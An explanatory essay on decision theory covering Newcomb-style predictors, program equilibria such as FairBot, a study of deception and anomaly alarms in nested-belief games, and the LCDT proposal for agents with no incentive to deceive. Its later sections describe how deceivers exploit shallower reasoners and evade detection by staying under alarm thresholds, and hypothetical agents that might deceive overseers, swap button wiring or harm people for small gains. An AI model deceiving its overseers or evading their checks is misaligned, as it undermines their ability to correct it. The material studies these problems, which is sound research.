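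Both sides agree that an agent should become a one-boxer if it can change its own program before the predictor reads it. Causal decision theory recommends this because the change will affect the prediction. The two sides disagree about what the agent should do once its choice can no longer affect the boxes.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue against the causal view using a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other program cooperates. The causal calculation gives 2*q* for cooperating and 2*q* + 1 for defecting, so defection always looks better by 1. But identical programs with identical inputs must do the same thing, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each.

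The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player matches the program's act with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* on the evidential calculation and defecting is worth 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 75%, which requires about 0.19 bits of mutual information between the players' acts if cooperating and defecting are equally likely. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know their program well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy. Cooperating with them is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.2.

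Counting every correlation can also go wrong. Suppose a predictor only asks people where they grew up, and fills the box for northerners. Half of the players are from the north, and 60% of them one-box, compared with 40% of southerners. One-boxers then average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000, but a northerner's box is full whatever she does. If she knows where she is from and how the predictor works, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and taking both has the higher expected payoff even on the evidential calculation.

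Soares and Fallenstein describe a case that this kind of knowledge doesn't fix. A trading program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. If either there is a scandal or the program would pay, but not both, she sends it a letter that explains this rule and asks for $100 million. Once the letter arrives, paying proves that there is no scandal and refusing proves that there is one, so the evidential calculation favors paying. But paying cannot prevent a scandal. A program that pays loses an average of $100.2 million, because it gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, while one that refuses loses an average of only $0.6 million.

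Soares and Fallenstein favour counting correlations that come from the agent's decision algorithm. This idea is part of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and they credit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Wolfgang Spohn with discovering it independently. The agent should reason as if it were choosing the algorithm's output wherever the algorithm runs, including inside a copy or a predictor's calculation. It would then cooperate with its copy and one-box, but refuse to pay the researcher, since the scandal doesn't depend on the algorithm. These are the intuitive answers, but the theory is not yet complete. It needs a way to work out what would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't actually give, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

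### What a predictor has to know

Few people ever meet a perfect predictor, but many face a mild form of Newcomb's problem, because other people can often tell how they will choose. Suppose the seller of the house has one last chance to name a price, and will ask either $16,000 or $19,000. He will ask for the lower price only if he thinks the buyer would walk away from the higher one. The house is worth $20,000 to her, so she gains $4,000 at the lower price and $1,000 at the higher one. If he reads her correctly with probability *p*, the two kinds of buyer gain, on average:

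- A buyer who would walk away from $19,000: 4,000*p*
- A buyer who would accept it: 4,000 − 3,000*p*

If *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%, a buyer does better by being someone who would walk away from a high price. But once the seller has asked for $19,000, accepting gains her $1,000 and walking away gains her nothing, so the causal and evidential calculations both favor accepting. To benefit from being someone who walks away, she has to choose a policy, a rule for what to do at each price, and keep to it when the price is high, as Soares and Fallenstein recommend.

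The seller needs only one bit of information about the buyer: whether she would walk away from $19,000. To predict that, he needs to model only the part of her that determines this choice. He may not even need to know what she thinks he expects, if she has a settled rule that doesn't depend on it.

Copies, too, need to share only the calculation that determines the choice. Two different calculators both give 12 for 7 + 5, although they may have no components in common. Similarly, two negotiators who have never met may reason alike about a simple offer and make the same choice, but write different letters about it afterwards. They share a short calculation, and their choices match only where that calculation determines them.

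How much of a person a predictor needs to model depends on how that person decides. Someone who always one-boxes on principle is easy to predict from that principle. But an undecided person who will go with whichever argument moves her more on the day uses much more of her state to decide, so the predictor may need to know her mood and which arguments she has heard recently.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

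In the puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent knows more about the predictor than the predictor knows about the agent. The predictor has only a short time to study the agent's code. The agent has enough time to run the predictor's entire program and see what it predicted. This should be an advantage, but it can leave the agent with $1,000:

1. The agent runs the predictor and finds out whether the second box is full.
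2. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can read in the agent's code that it will find out the prediction and then take whatever brings more money. A short argument shows that this will be both boxes.
4. The predictor therefore leaves the second box empty.

An agent too weak to run the predictor might know only that the predictor is usually right. If so, the agent would one-box on the evidential calculation, and it would get $1,000,000 if the predictor could follow that reasoning. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it has a better model of the predictor.

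In an ordinary decision, free information can't lower an agent's expected payoff, because the agent can always ignore it. An agent that simulates the predictor can also ignore what it learns, and if it one-boxes anyway, it still gets the million. But an agent that always picks the better act given what it knows can't ignore the information, and it loses the million because the predictor responds to how it would use that information.

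The outcome depends on the proof system each player uses as well as on computing power. In one formal version, one player searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and the other in set theory, which is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false. If the agent searches a limited number of proofs in set theory and the predictor searches without limit in Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that the predictor will be right about it. It therefore proves that one-boxing brings $1,000,000, and one-boxes. If they swap systems and limits, the agent can work out the prediction but can't prove that the predictor's system is reliable. It then treats the prediction as a fact unrelated to its choice, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

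Nesov suggests extending his diagonal rule, which kept an agent from discovering its own choice, so that the agent also avoids learning the prediction too early. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will one-box, and predicts two-boxing if it doesn't find one. The agent's rule is to take both boxes if it discovers a prediction of one-boxing within its first *M* steps. As before, if nothing false gets proved, the agent can't discover such a prediction in that time, so the rule never applies. The agent may still prove that *if* it one-boxes, the predictor will have predicted this, and it can then one-box at once. A decision this quick may be simple enough for the weak predictor to follow.

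In the comments, Wei Dai objects that running the predictor would amount to proving what it predicts. Nesov replies that the agent decides long before it finishes running the predictor. Wei Dai also asks how the agent would know which parts of the world to shield itself from in this way. Nesov tentatively answers that it could do so for all kinds of facts, as long as it can still predict the consequences of each of its actions. He leaves open whether the method works, including the proof that the agent one-boxes and that the predictor foresees this.

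In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) has the agent choose a policy while it still knows little. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. After running the inductor briefly, the agent picks a policy for using whatever it learns later, then lets the inductor continue and follows the policy. When it chooses, it doesn't know the prediction but can see that one-boxing policies go with full boxes. Suppose the agent has a million steps and chooses its policy after 20. A predictor with a thousand steps can't follow the whole computation, but it can follow the first 20 steps and see that the agent has settled on one-boxing.

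The weakness is in choosing when to stop and pick a policy. If the agent picks too early, its beliefs are too chaotic for it to choose sensibly, but if it waits too long, it has already learned what it needed not to know. Demski offers no principled way to find the right moment and calls the method a "dirty trick". A commenter, Martín Soto, argues that no general solution can exist, because an agent would have to know in advance which information it would be better off ignoring.

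Demski also thinks his method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. But it sometimes acts at random to learn what happens, and if it crosses for this reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The argument that the method fails uses Löb's theorem, by which a proof system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*.

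Let *P* be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". If *P* were provable, the agent would find the proof and cross only as a random trial, so the troll would blow up the bridge whenever the agent crossed, and *P* would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. It then avoids a bridge that would have been safe to cross on purpose. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because the agent is allowed more time on each successive problem and eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubts it in the comments.

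### Programs that compare their code

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's code and then chooses an act, so each program is a predictor of the other. The game here is the same prisoner's dilemma as before, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, so the player who switched gets at most 1. CliqueBot has almost no model of its opponent, yet it makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs of this type can support any outcome that independently chosen strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can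 force on them.

CliqueBot defects even against programs that differ from it only trivially. In a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP, episode 49), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its text, or if one is written "if equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other "if different, defect, else cooperate". A program that looks for a particular word instead of comparing the whole text tolerates more differences but is easier to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

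A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could run the other program and copy the result. But if both programs do this, they simulate each other in an endless loop.

A fixed cut-off stops the loop, but the default at the bottom then determines what both programs do. Suppose each program passes on a counter that falls by one with every simulation, and outputs a default move when the counter reaches zero. Each level above copies the one below. If the default is to defect, both programs defect, wherever the counter starts. If the default is to cooperate, both cooperate, but an opponent that knows where the counter starts can tell a simulation from the real game, so it can cooperate in every simulation and then defect in the real game.

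### Stopping at random

Oesterheld's solution, which he published in 2019, is to stop the nesting at random. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and does the same. With ε at 0.05, it is only a few lines long:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < 0.05:
        return 'cooperate'
    return opponent(fairbot)
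```

When two of these play each other, each run has a 5% chance of being the last. The probability that a chain ends after exactly *n* runs is

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ ε,

so its average length is 1/ε, or 20 runs. Only about 0.6% of chains continue past 100 runs. The last run in a chain always cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

The default at the bottom still decides the outcome, but an opponent can no longer exploit it by looking at a counter. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that this works much like a repeated game that might end after any round, where players can't save their defection for the last round because they don't know when it will be.

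Suppose FairBot's opponent cooperates with probability *c*. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*c*.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent does best by always cooperating, so two FairBots are in equilibrium. When ε is 0.05, for example, the opponent gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting.

FairBot has the opponent's code and can run it, but it keeps only one bit of the result, which is whether the opponent cooperates with it. The opponent's reasons for cooperating and the formatting of its code make no difference, so FairBot cooperates with any program that cooperates with it. This includes a program that cooperates with everyone, against which FairBot gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

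### Cooperating by proof

A program can also predict its opponent by reasoning about the opponent's code instead of running it. A Löbian FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two of these FairBots cooperate with each other, even though neither commits first. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also led Demski's agent to avoid a safe bridge.

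Let *P* be "both programs cooperate". If *P* is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. This implication is itself provable from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem *P* is provable. The programs find the proof and cooperate. Neither has to simulate the other, so there is no loop and no need for a random stop.

The simplest version of this argument lets the programs search through proofs of any length, which no real program has time to do. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two programs with limited searches still cooperate if their limits are high enough. A usable program would still need a much better way to find the proof than checking every possible text, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 symbols.

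The proof must also be about the opponent's actual code. Two short FairBots are easy to reason about, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. Simulation works on any program that finishes running, even one nobody understands. But a proof only has to cover the code that determines the choice, so it can handle programs that would take far too long to run, like the earlier one that counts to 10³⁰.

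### How far simulation can go

Some games need more than one simulation. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can either return $4 or keep it all. Both are better off if she sends the money and he returns $4 than if she keeps it, but once she has sent it, Bob gains more by keeping everything.

Suppose Ann's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If Bob's program keeps everything with probability *q*, his average gain is

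(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*).

This is $2 when *q* is zero, but $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, so it pays Bob to cheat occasionally. If Ann's program instead simulates Bob's twice, with independent randomness, and sends the money only if he returns $4 both times, his average gain becomes

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*).

This now reaches its maximum of $2 when Bob never cheats. Ann needs exactly one more simulation, and Bob's program can return the money without modelling hers.

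With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit. If each FairBot simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts an average of 1.9 more, so the tenth level has over 600 runs on average. The chance that such a game ever ends is only ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%, where ε = 0.05 is the chance that a FairBot simulates neither player.

A program could avoid this by simulating one of the others at random. This works in some games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma where a program that detects a defection can defect too, but not when a program has to punish a particular player. If Ann's program detects a defection by Bob's program, Bob's may be responding to a defection it detected when simulating Carol's, and Ann's program can't determine which of them to punish.

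Cooper and colleagues make these programs halt by having each one draw a random depth before it simulates anyone. It then runs the others with altered random inputs, so that each level draws a smaller depth than the one above and the process ends. If the programs also store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time stays manageable. With a shared source of randomness, these programs can support any average payoffs the players can jointly reach, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to.

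Without shared randomness, simulation can fail to deter defection. In another of their examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If only the first pirate defects, she gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose her program defects with probability 3/4. The other two each see her defect in simulation about 3/4 of the time, but independently, so both hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games. She then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. If they punish her by defecting themselves, she still averages about 10.66.

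Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use each other only by running them cannot keep all three pirates cooperating without shared randomness, provided that no program can refuse to halt as a punishment. Three CliqueBots could keep the pirates cooperating, but an extra space in one program's source code would end the cooperation. It is still not known exactly which outcomes simulation can support without shared randomness.

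## Deception and the opponent who reasons one level deeper

Programs that can read each other's code can hide little from each other. Most agents have to infer what others want and know from how they act, which gives each agent a reason to act misleadingly. An agent deceives another when it acts to give the other a false belief that it can use. Suppose the buyer in the house sale fakes a phone call about another house. The seller concludes that she has another option and lowers his price.

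Write *a* for her act, β(a) for what the seller believes after he sees it, and r(β) for his reply to that belief. Her payoff is then

u(a, r(β(a))).

To plan the call, she has to know how his belief β depends on her action *a*, which takes a nesting depth of one. With a depth-zero model, such as "he lowers his price after phone calls", she could use the same trick, but only after seeing it work, and the model wouldn't help her invent a different trick.

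Trial and error can entirely replace a model of the target's beliefs. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parasite that passes for an ant and steals food from the colony. It needs no idea of what the guards believe, because natural selection has already found an appearance that works. The paper also distinguishes deception from other kinds of manipulation. Someone who uses a rod to pull their coin back out of a vending machine manipulates the machine but doesn't deceive it, because it has no beliefs.

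Alon and colleagues formally define a deceptive policy as one that meets several conditions. It must yield at least as much reward as any other policy. For some time, the victim must find a false account of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one, and this false belief must lead the victim to act against its own interests. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim. Deception in the everyday sense doesn't require this last condition, since the fake call may well fool a seller who knows that buyers sometimes fake calls but thinks it rare. Alon and colleagues include it because they study victims who cannot conceive of the trick at all.

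### A game with two payoff tables

A simplified version of one of their games shows what each level of reasoning gains. A fair coin toss selects one of two tables, and only Ann sees which. In each of twelve rounds, Ann picks a row while Bob picks a column, and he owes her the amount where they meet (she owes him if it is negative). They see each other's choices after every round, but learn the payments only at the end.

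| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Alon and colleagues start counting levels at −1, for a player with no model of anyone. Their numbers are therefore one lower than those in the guessing games and equal the nesting depth of the player's model.

At level −1, Ann treats Bob's choice as random. In Table 1, the top row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row 2/3, so she plays top. In Table 2, she plays bottom. Her choice reveals which table is in play, so we can call her honest.

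Bob at level 0 is a learner who assumes Ann is honest. In the first round he would lose 2 on average with any column, so he picks at random. After seeing her play Top, he knows the game is Table 1, so he plays Middle and loses nothing from then on.

Ann at level 1 knows how Bob, the learner, will interpret her moves. In Table 1 she plays bottom, which lowers her expected payoff in the first round by 4/3. Bob concludes that the game is Table 2 and plays Left, expecting to lose nothing, but he loses 4. Both rows give Ann the same payoff against Left, so she can keep playing bottom, and Bob never sees a reason to change his mind.

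Bob at level 2 is a sceptic who expects exactly this. He reads "bottom" as a sign of Table 1 and plays Right, which gains him 2. He can do so from the first round, because a deceiver always picks the row in which Right pays him. Ann expected Left, and she puts his choices down to random slips. These are the results when the coin has picked Table 1:

| Ann | Bob | Ann's first round | Each later round | Ann's total |
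|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (−1) | Learner (0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Deceiver (1) | Learner (0) | 2/3 | 4 | 44.7 |
| Deceiver (1) | Sceptic (2) | −2 | −2 | −24 |

Ann gains almost 43 points by deceiving the learner, and Bob gains almost 69 by being sceptical of the deceiver. Alon and colleagues simulated a version in which Ann doesn't always know the table. Their deceiver ended up an average of 7 points ahead of the learner, close to the 7.4 per round here, and their sceptic also gained 2 per round.

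### Why the learner never finds out

The learner has two hypotheses, an honest Ann with Table 1 and an honest Ann with Table 2. Neither describes an Ann who knows how he interprets her moves. To describe her, he would need a model of someone who models a level-0 Bob, and he would then no longer be at level 0. The same holds at every level. An opponent at level *k* + 1 models an agent at level *k*, so the agent would need level *k* + 2 to model that opponent, and an opponent at level *k* + 3 could then model the agent.

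Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the gap, because it only compares the hypotheses an agent already has. Suppose Ann's actions so far had a probability of one in a billion under one of Bob's two hypotheses and one in a trillion under the other. If Bob started out undecided between them, he is now 99.9% sure of the first, although both predicted her behaviour terribly.

An agent with a truncated recursive model cannot represent an opponent who reasons more deeply than the model goes. Alon and colleagues say the paradox of self-reference imposes this limit in every framework of recursive modelling, but agents that share a reflective oracle can include each other among their hypotheses without any of them having to be a level above the rest. An agent without such an oracle can still check whether *any* of its hypotheses fits the data, which applying Bayes' rule does not test.

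### An alarm for opponents that fit no model

ℵ-IPOMDP adds this question to an interactive POMDP, the planning method with nested beliefs from the section on truncation. ℵ (aleph) stands for everything outside the agent's set of models. When the agent finds that its opponent falls outside this set, it stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy.

The main test is an ultimatum game with twelve rounds. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything. There are three senders at level −1. One makes random offers whatever the receiver does. Of the other two, one wants to keep at least 0.1 of each unit and the other at least 0.5. Both open with an offer near zero, raise it after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance.

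The level-0 receiver knows these three types and usually recognises the sender's type from the first offer. If the sender has a threshold, the receiver rejects its offers until they stop improving. It accepts anything from the random sender, because rejecting an offer can't improve the next one.

A level-1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple sender with a threshold would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers each time, so twelve offers of 0.1 in a row are as probable as any other sequence of twelve. The receiver still believes that the sender is random and accepts the low offers. The receiver gets about 0.1 per round, whereas a random sender would have given it 0.5 on average. Depending on its threshold, the deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the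 receiver expects.

The alarm runs two checks on every type of opponent that the receiver can model:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. It then compares how well the real sequence compresses. Repeated low offers compress too well to look random. If a type's acts don't depend on the history, the receiver can simply compare how often each act occurs with how often it should.
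- **Expected reward.** The receiver also simulates how much it should have earned from that type by now, and checks its real total against the results.

Two settings, δ for behaviour and ω for reward, determine how strict the checks are. With a setting of 0.1, a value passes if it lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated values, and higher settings narrow the range. A type that fails either check is ruled out for the rest of the game. Once every type is ruled out, the receiver rejects all further offers, so neither player earns anything more.

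The punishment harms the receiver too, and is meant as a deterrent. A sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the receiver, including its alarm, so it can foresee the punishment and avoid triggering it. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, both deceivers still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and make some higher ones. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With both at 0.3, the sender with the lower threshold set off the alarm after six rounds, and the ratio still fell.

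However, a fairer split can leave both players poorer. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings. Against the deceiver with the lower threshold, most combinations raised the receiver's earnings above 0.1 per round. The best doubled them, but some cut them by more than half. Against the deceiver with the higher threshold, the receiver gained only when both settings were 0.1. Otherwise the game soon broke down and both players earned less.

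### False alarms and better disguises

A receiver with the alarm also does worse against a sender that really is random. Its average falls from 0.5 per round to about 0.4 at the loosest settings and almost nothing at the strictest. The chance of a false alarm during the game is a little under one half with both settings at 0.1, and close to 1 with both high. False alarms are common because a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile excludes about a fifth of random senders in any one round. The receiver applies two such checks every round and cannot readmit a type it has excluded. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

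On these figures, the receiver gains at most about 0.1 per round from the alarm against a deceiver and loses at least as much against a random sender. The alarm therefore helps overall only if deceivers are at least as common as random senders, or if it deters enough deceivers.

In the game with two tables, the alarm protects Ann, the would-be deceiver. Payments stay hidden until the end, so only the check on behaviour can trigger it. A level-1 Ann expects Bob to play Left, and when he keeps playing Right, his play matches no Bob she can model. She then switches to the row with the better worst case. In Table 1 that is top, the honest choice, which has a minimum of 0 instead of −2. Bob's best reply is Middle, so both get 0 per round from then on, whereas Ann had been losing 2.

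The alarm would not help the learner in the simplified game. Alon and colleagues argue that a deceiver must behave untypically at some point, because the victim already gives the best reply to typical behaviour. That argument holds in the ultimatum game, where the offer determines what the receiver gets. But if Ann always plays bottom in Table 1, she does exactly what an honest Ann would do in Table 2. Left is the best reply to that behaviour in one table and the worst in the other, and Bob can't tell which table he is in until he sees his payoff.

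They do list a perfect disguise among the limits of their method. They also concede that a deceiver can calculate when the alarm will go off and stay just short of triggering it, and that the best settings against one opponent are not the best against another. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues state that the defence gives deeper opponents one more thing to manipulate, although it leaves them less room to do so.

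The alarm also can't distinguish deception from other reasons an opponent might fit no model. The opponent may have made a mistake or be acting erratically, or the agent may have started with the wrong beliefs about ordinary opponents. An opponent that is more generous than expected also sets off the check on reward. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with a degree of fit and letting the agent learn the alarm's settings. They leave both to future work, along with tests against deceivers at level 2 and above.

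### Too much depth

The sceptic did well against the deceiver, but he does badly against an honest Ann. When she plays Top in Table 1, he takes it for a trick, concludes that they are in Table 2 and plays Right. He loses 2 points every round, or 24 over twelve rounds, while the learner would have lost 2 in total.

Alon and colleagues describe an everyday version of this. You wave at a friend in the street, and she doesn't wave back. The simplest explanation is that she didn't see you. A deeper one is that she saw you and chose to ignore you, and an even deeper one is that she followed you there to upset you by ignoring you.

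*Between Prudence and Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulated agents that reason too deeply for the opponent they have. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the simulations with a longer ultimatum game of twelve rounds, choices that were less random, and two kinds of receiver, one of which wanted at least 0.35 per round. It kept the same three simple senders, a level-1 deceiver, and receivers at levels 0 and 2. The results were averaged over 20 runs of each pairing.

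The extra depth helped against the level-1 deceiver. The level-2 receiver recognised that the sender was only pretending to act randomly, and it bluffed in return. A receiver that would have accepted any offer rejected low ones, as if it were the receiver that wanted 0.35. This got better offers from the deceiver with the higher threshold and narrowed the sender's lead.

The same receiver made mistakes against simpler senders. For example, it was slow to accept that a random sender was random, because a deceiver would try to look random. It needed five rounds on average, compared with two for the level-0 receiver.

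The other mistake led to a larger loss. A level-2 receiver has models of the level-1 deceiver and the random sender, but not of a simple sender with a threshold. This sender opens with an offer of nothing, which a deceiver posing as random would avoid, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. It then accepts most of the low offers. The sender only improves an offer after a rejection, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct this belief. A level-0 receiver would have rejected the first few offers and got far more.

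Alon and colleagues propose this as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people see hostile intentions behind innocent behaviour. Their simulations only partly fit that account. Suspicion delayed recognition of a random sender by three rounds, but the severe loss came when the receiver mistook purposeful behaviour for random behaviour and stopped trying to influence it. The study had no human players.

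A further test raised the randomness setting from 0.01 to 1, which made everyone's choices much noisier. The level-0 receiver could then hardly identify anyone. The level-2 receiver still mistook a random sender for a level-1 sender, but it no longer suspected a trick because it now thought the sender was well-meaning but made mistakes. Ambiguous behaviour therefore made the receiver suspicious only if the receiver also believed that the sender meant every offer.

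In both games, the certainty that comes with deeper reasoning is more of a problem than the depth itself. The sceptical Bob gives no probability to an honest Ann. Suppose instead that he thinks she is honest with probability *h*, and he sees her play bottom. He then faces Table 2 with probability *h* and Table 1 otherwise, so on average he loses 4(1 − *h*) by playing Left and 4*h* − 2 by playing Right, which breaks even at *h* = 1/2. Middle is never better than Right. He should play Left if *h* is above 3/4 and Right if it is below. To choose well, he needs both the deeper and the shallower model, and a rough idea of how common each kind of Ann is. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, accordingly treat the choice of depth as a separate step that comes before any reasoning at that depth.

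### Agents that see no point in deceiving

The defences so far are for the victim to use. Another approach is to build an agent that has no reason to deceive. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a decision theory with this aim in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). They call it "lonely" causal decision theory because the agent assumes that nothing it does can affect what any other agent decides.

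The agent starts with an ordinary causal diagram, follows every path from its own decision to another agent's decision, and cuts the last arrow before that agent. It does the same for its own future decisions. Each of those decisions still needs a probability, so the agent takes a fixed prior over its own act and averages:

P(reply) = Σ P(a) · P(reply | a).

The agent deliberately discards the correlation between its act and the reply, which leaves a marginal distribution. The driver who kept separate tallies for two lanes lost that kind of information by accident. The agent makes the cuts only when making a decision, so it can still learn from a full model in which its acts influence others.

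The rule makes Ann honest. Suppose she plays against the learner in Table 1 and her prior gives each row a probability of one half. She expects Bob to play Left or Middle with equal probability in the second round, whatever she does in the first. The later rounds look the same to her either way, so she compares only the first-round payoffs of 2 and 2/3, and plays top.

Shimi and Hubinger illustrate the rule with a problem they call iterated imitation. An agent has to match a human's choice between two actions over several rounds. It knows in advance what the human will do in every round except the last. In the last round, the human copies the agent if the agent got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise picks at random. A match in the last round is worth far more than the others.

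Suppose there are eleven rounds, and a match is worth 1 in each of the first ten and 100 in the last. An agent that imitates faithfully gets 10 for the early rounds and an average of 50 for the last, for a total of 60. An agent that gets the first ten wrong on purpose gets 100. An agent using either causal or evidential decision theory would therefore make the deliberate mistakes. The lonely agent has cut every arrow from its early choices to the human's last one, so it expects the mistakes only to lose it 10 points, and it imitates faithfully.

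It can still plan far ahead, for example to build a factory, as long as the plan's success doesn't depend on influencing an agent. It also has to know which parts of its diagram are agents. If it represents a person as a collection of cells, none of which counts as an agent, it will cut nothing and may still deceive that person.

The obvious drawback is that the agent has no reason to ask for help. If it needs someone to open a door, it expects the door to be just as likely to open whether it asks or keeps quiet. For the same reason, an agent whose reward depends on a person's approval has no reason to prefer one action to another. Shimi and Hubinger accept this drawback because they want the agent to predict what a person, or an imagined group of people consulting each other, would do, and then do the same. That requires an accurate model of people but no influence over them.

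### The burnt kite

In the comments, Joe Collman objects that the cuts leave the agent with a model that contradicts itself. Suppose you are flying a kite, and the agent can either remark on the weather or burn the kite. It gives equal probabilities to your moving the kite left, moving it right and gesturing angrily. It isn't allowed to change these probabilities if it burns the kite, so it must then believe both that the kite is gone and that there is a two-thirds chance you are flying it.

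Collman sees only two ways out of the contradiction. The agent could decide that burning the kite has no effect, but almost everything an agent does changes someone's options a little, so it would have to conclude that its acts have almost no effect on anything. Otherwise it has to live with the contradiction, and he doesn't see how such an agent could predict anything reliably.

Shimi replies that the model isn't really incoherent, because when the agent decides, it has only the diagram with the arrows cut, which no longer contains the knowledge that would expose the contradiction. Hubinger is willing to accept the incoherence. He says it appears only when the agent decides, while the agent learns from its intact model, and he asks what harm it would do.

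According to Koen Holtman, another commenter, the agent would predict that after the fire you would mime flying a kite, perhaps holding a string with nothing on the end. The calculation still produces an answer, but it may be a strange one.

Collman is right about the logic. You can't fly a kite that doesn't exist, so the probability that you are flying it can't exceed the probability that it exists. After the fire, the agent gives flying the kite a probability of two-thirds and the kite's existence a probability of zero, and no joint distribution over possible worlds has those marginals. The driver who wrongly assumed that the lanes were independent at least had a consistent picture of a possible bridge. Shimi's reply shows that the agent won't notice the contradiction, but that doesn't improve its predictions.

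Whether this matters depends on what the agent has to do. Collman replies to Hubinger that the agent might delete itself to free some disk space, because it assumes its future self will act the same regardless. It might also do other agents great harm through their choices in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. According to another comment, it could swap the wires behind two buttons. It would not expect to change which button you press, but it could still change what the button does.

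Hubinger grants that the agent may behave badly, but he wants it to do so openly during training, when its developers can see and correct it. An agent that doesn't expect to influence its overseers has no reason to pretend to behave well. Shimi and the commenter also agree that, in the buttons case, the agent would make no effort to hide the wiring.

Collman then argues that the job Shimi and Hubinger have in mind, accurately simulating a group of people, may require the agent to build parts that are agents themselves. It would then ignore any effect its adjustments have through those parts, and so misjudge what the adjustments do to the simulation. Hubinger calls this a real concern. He hopes the agent could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but he accepts that there may be no efficient way to do it.
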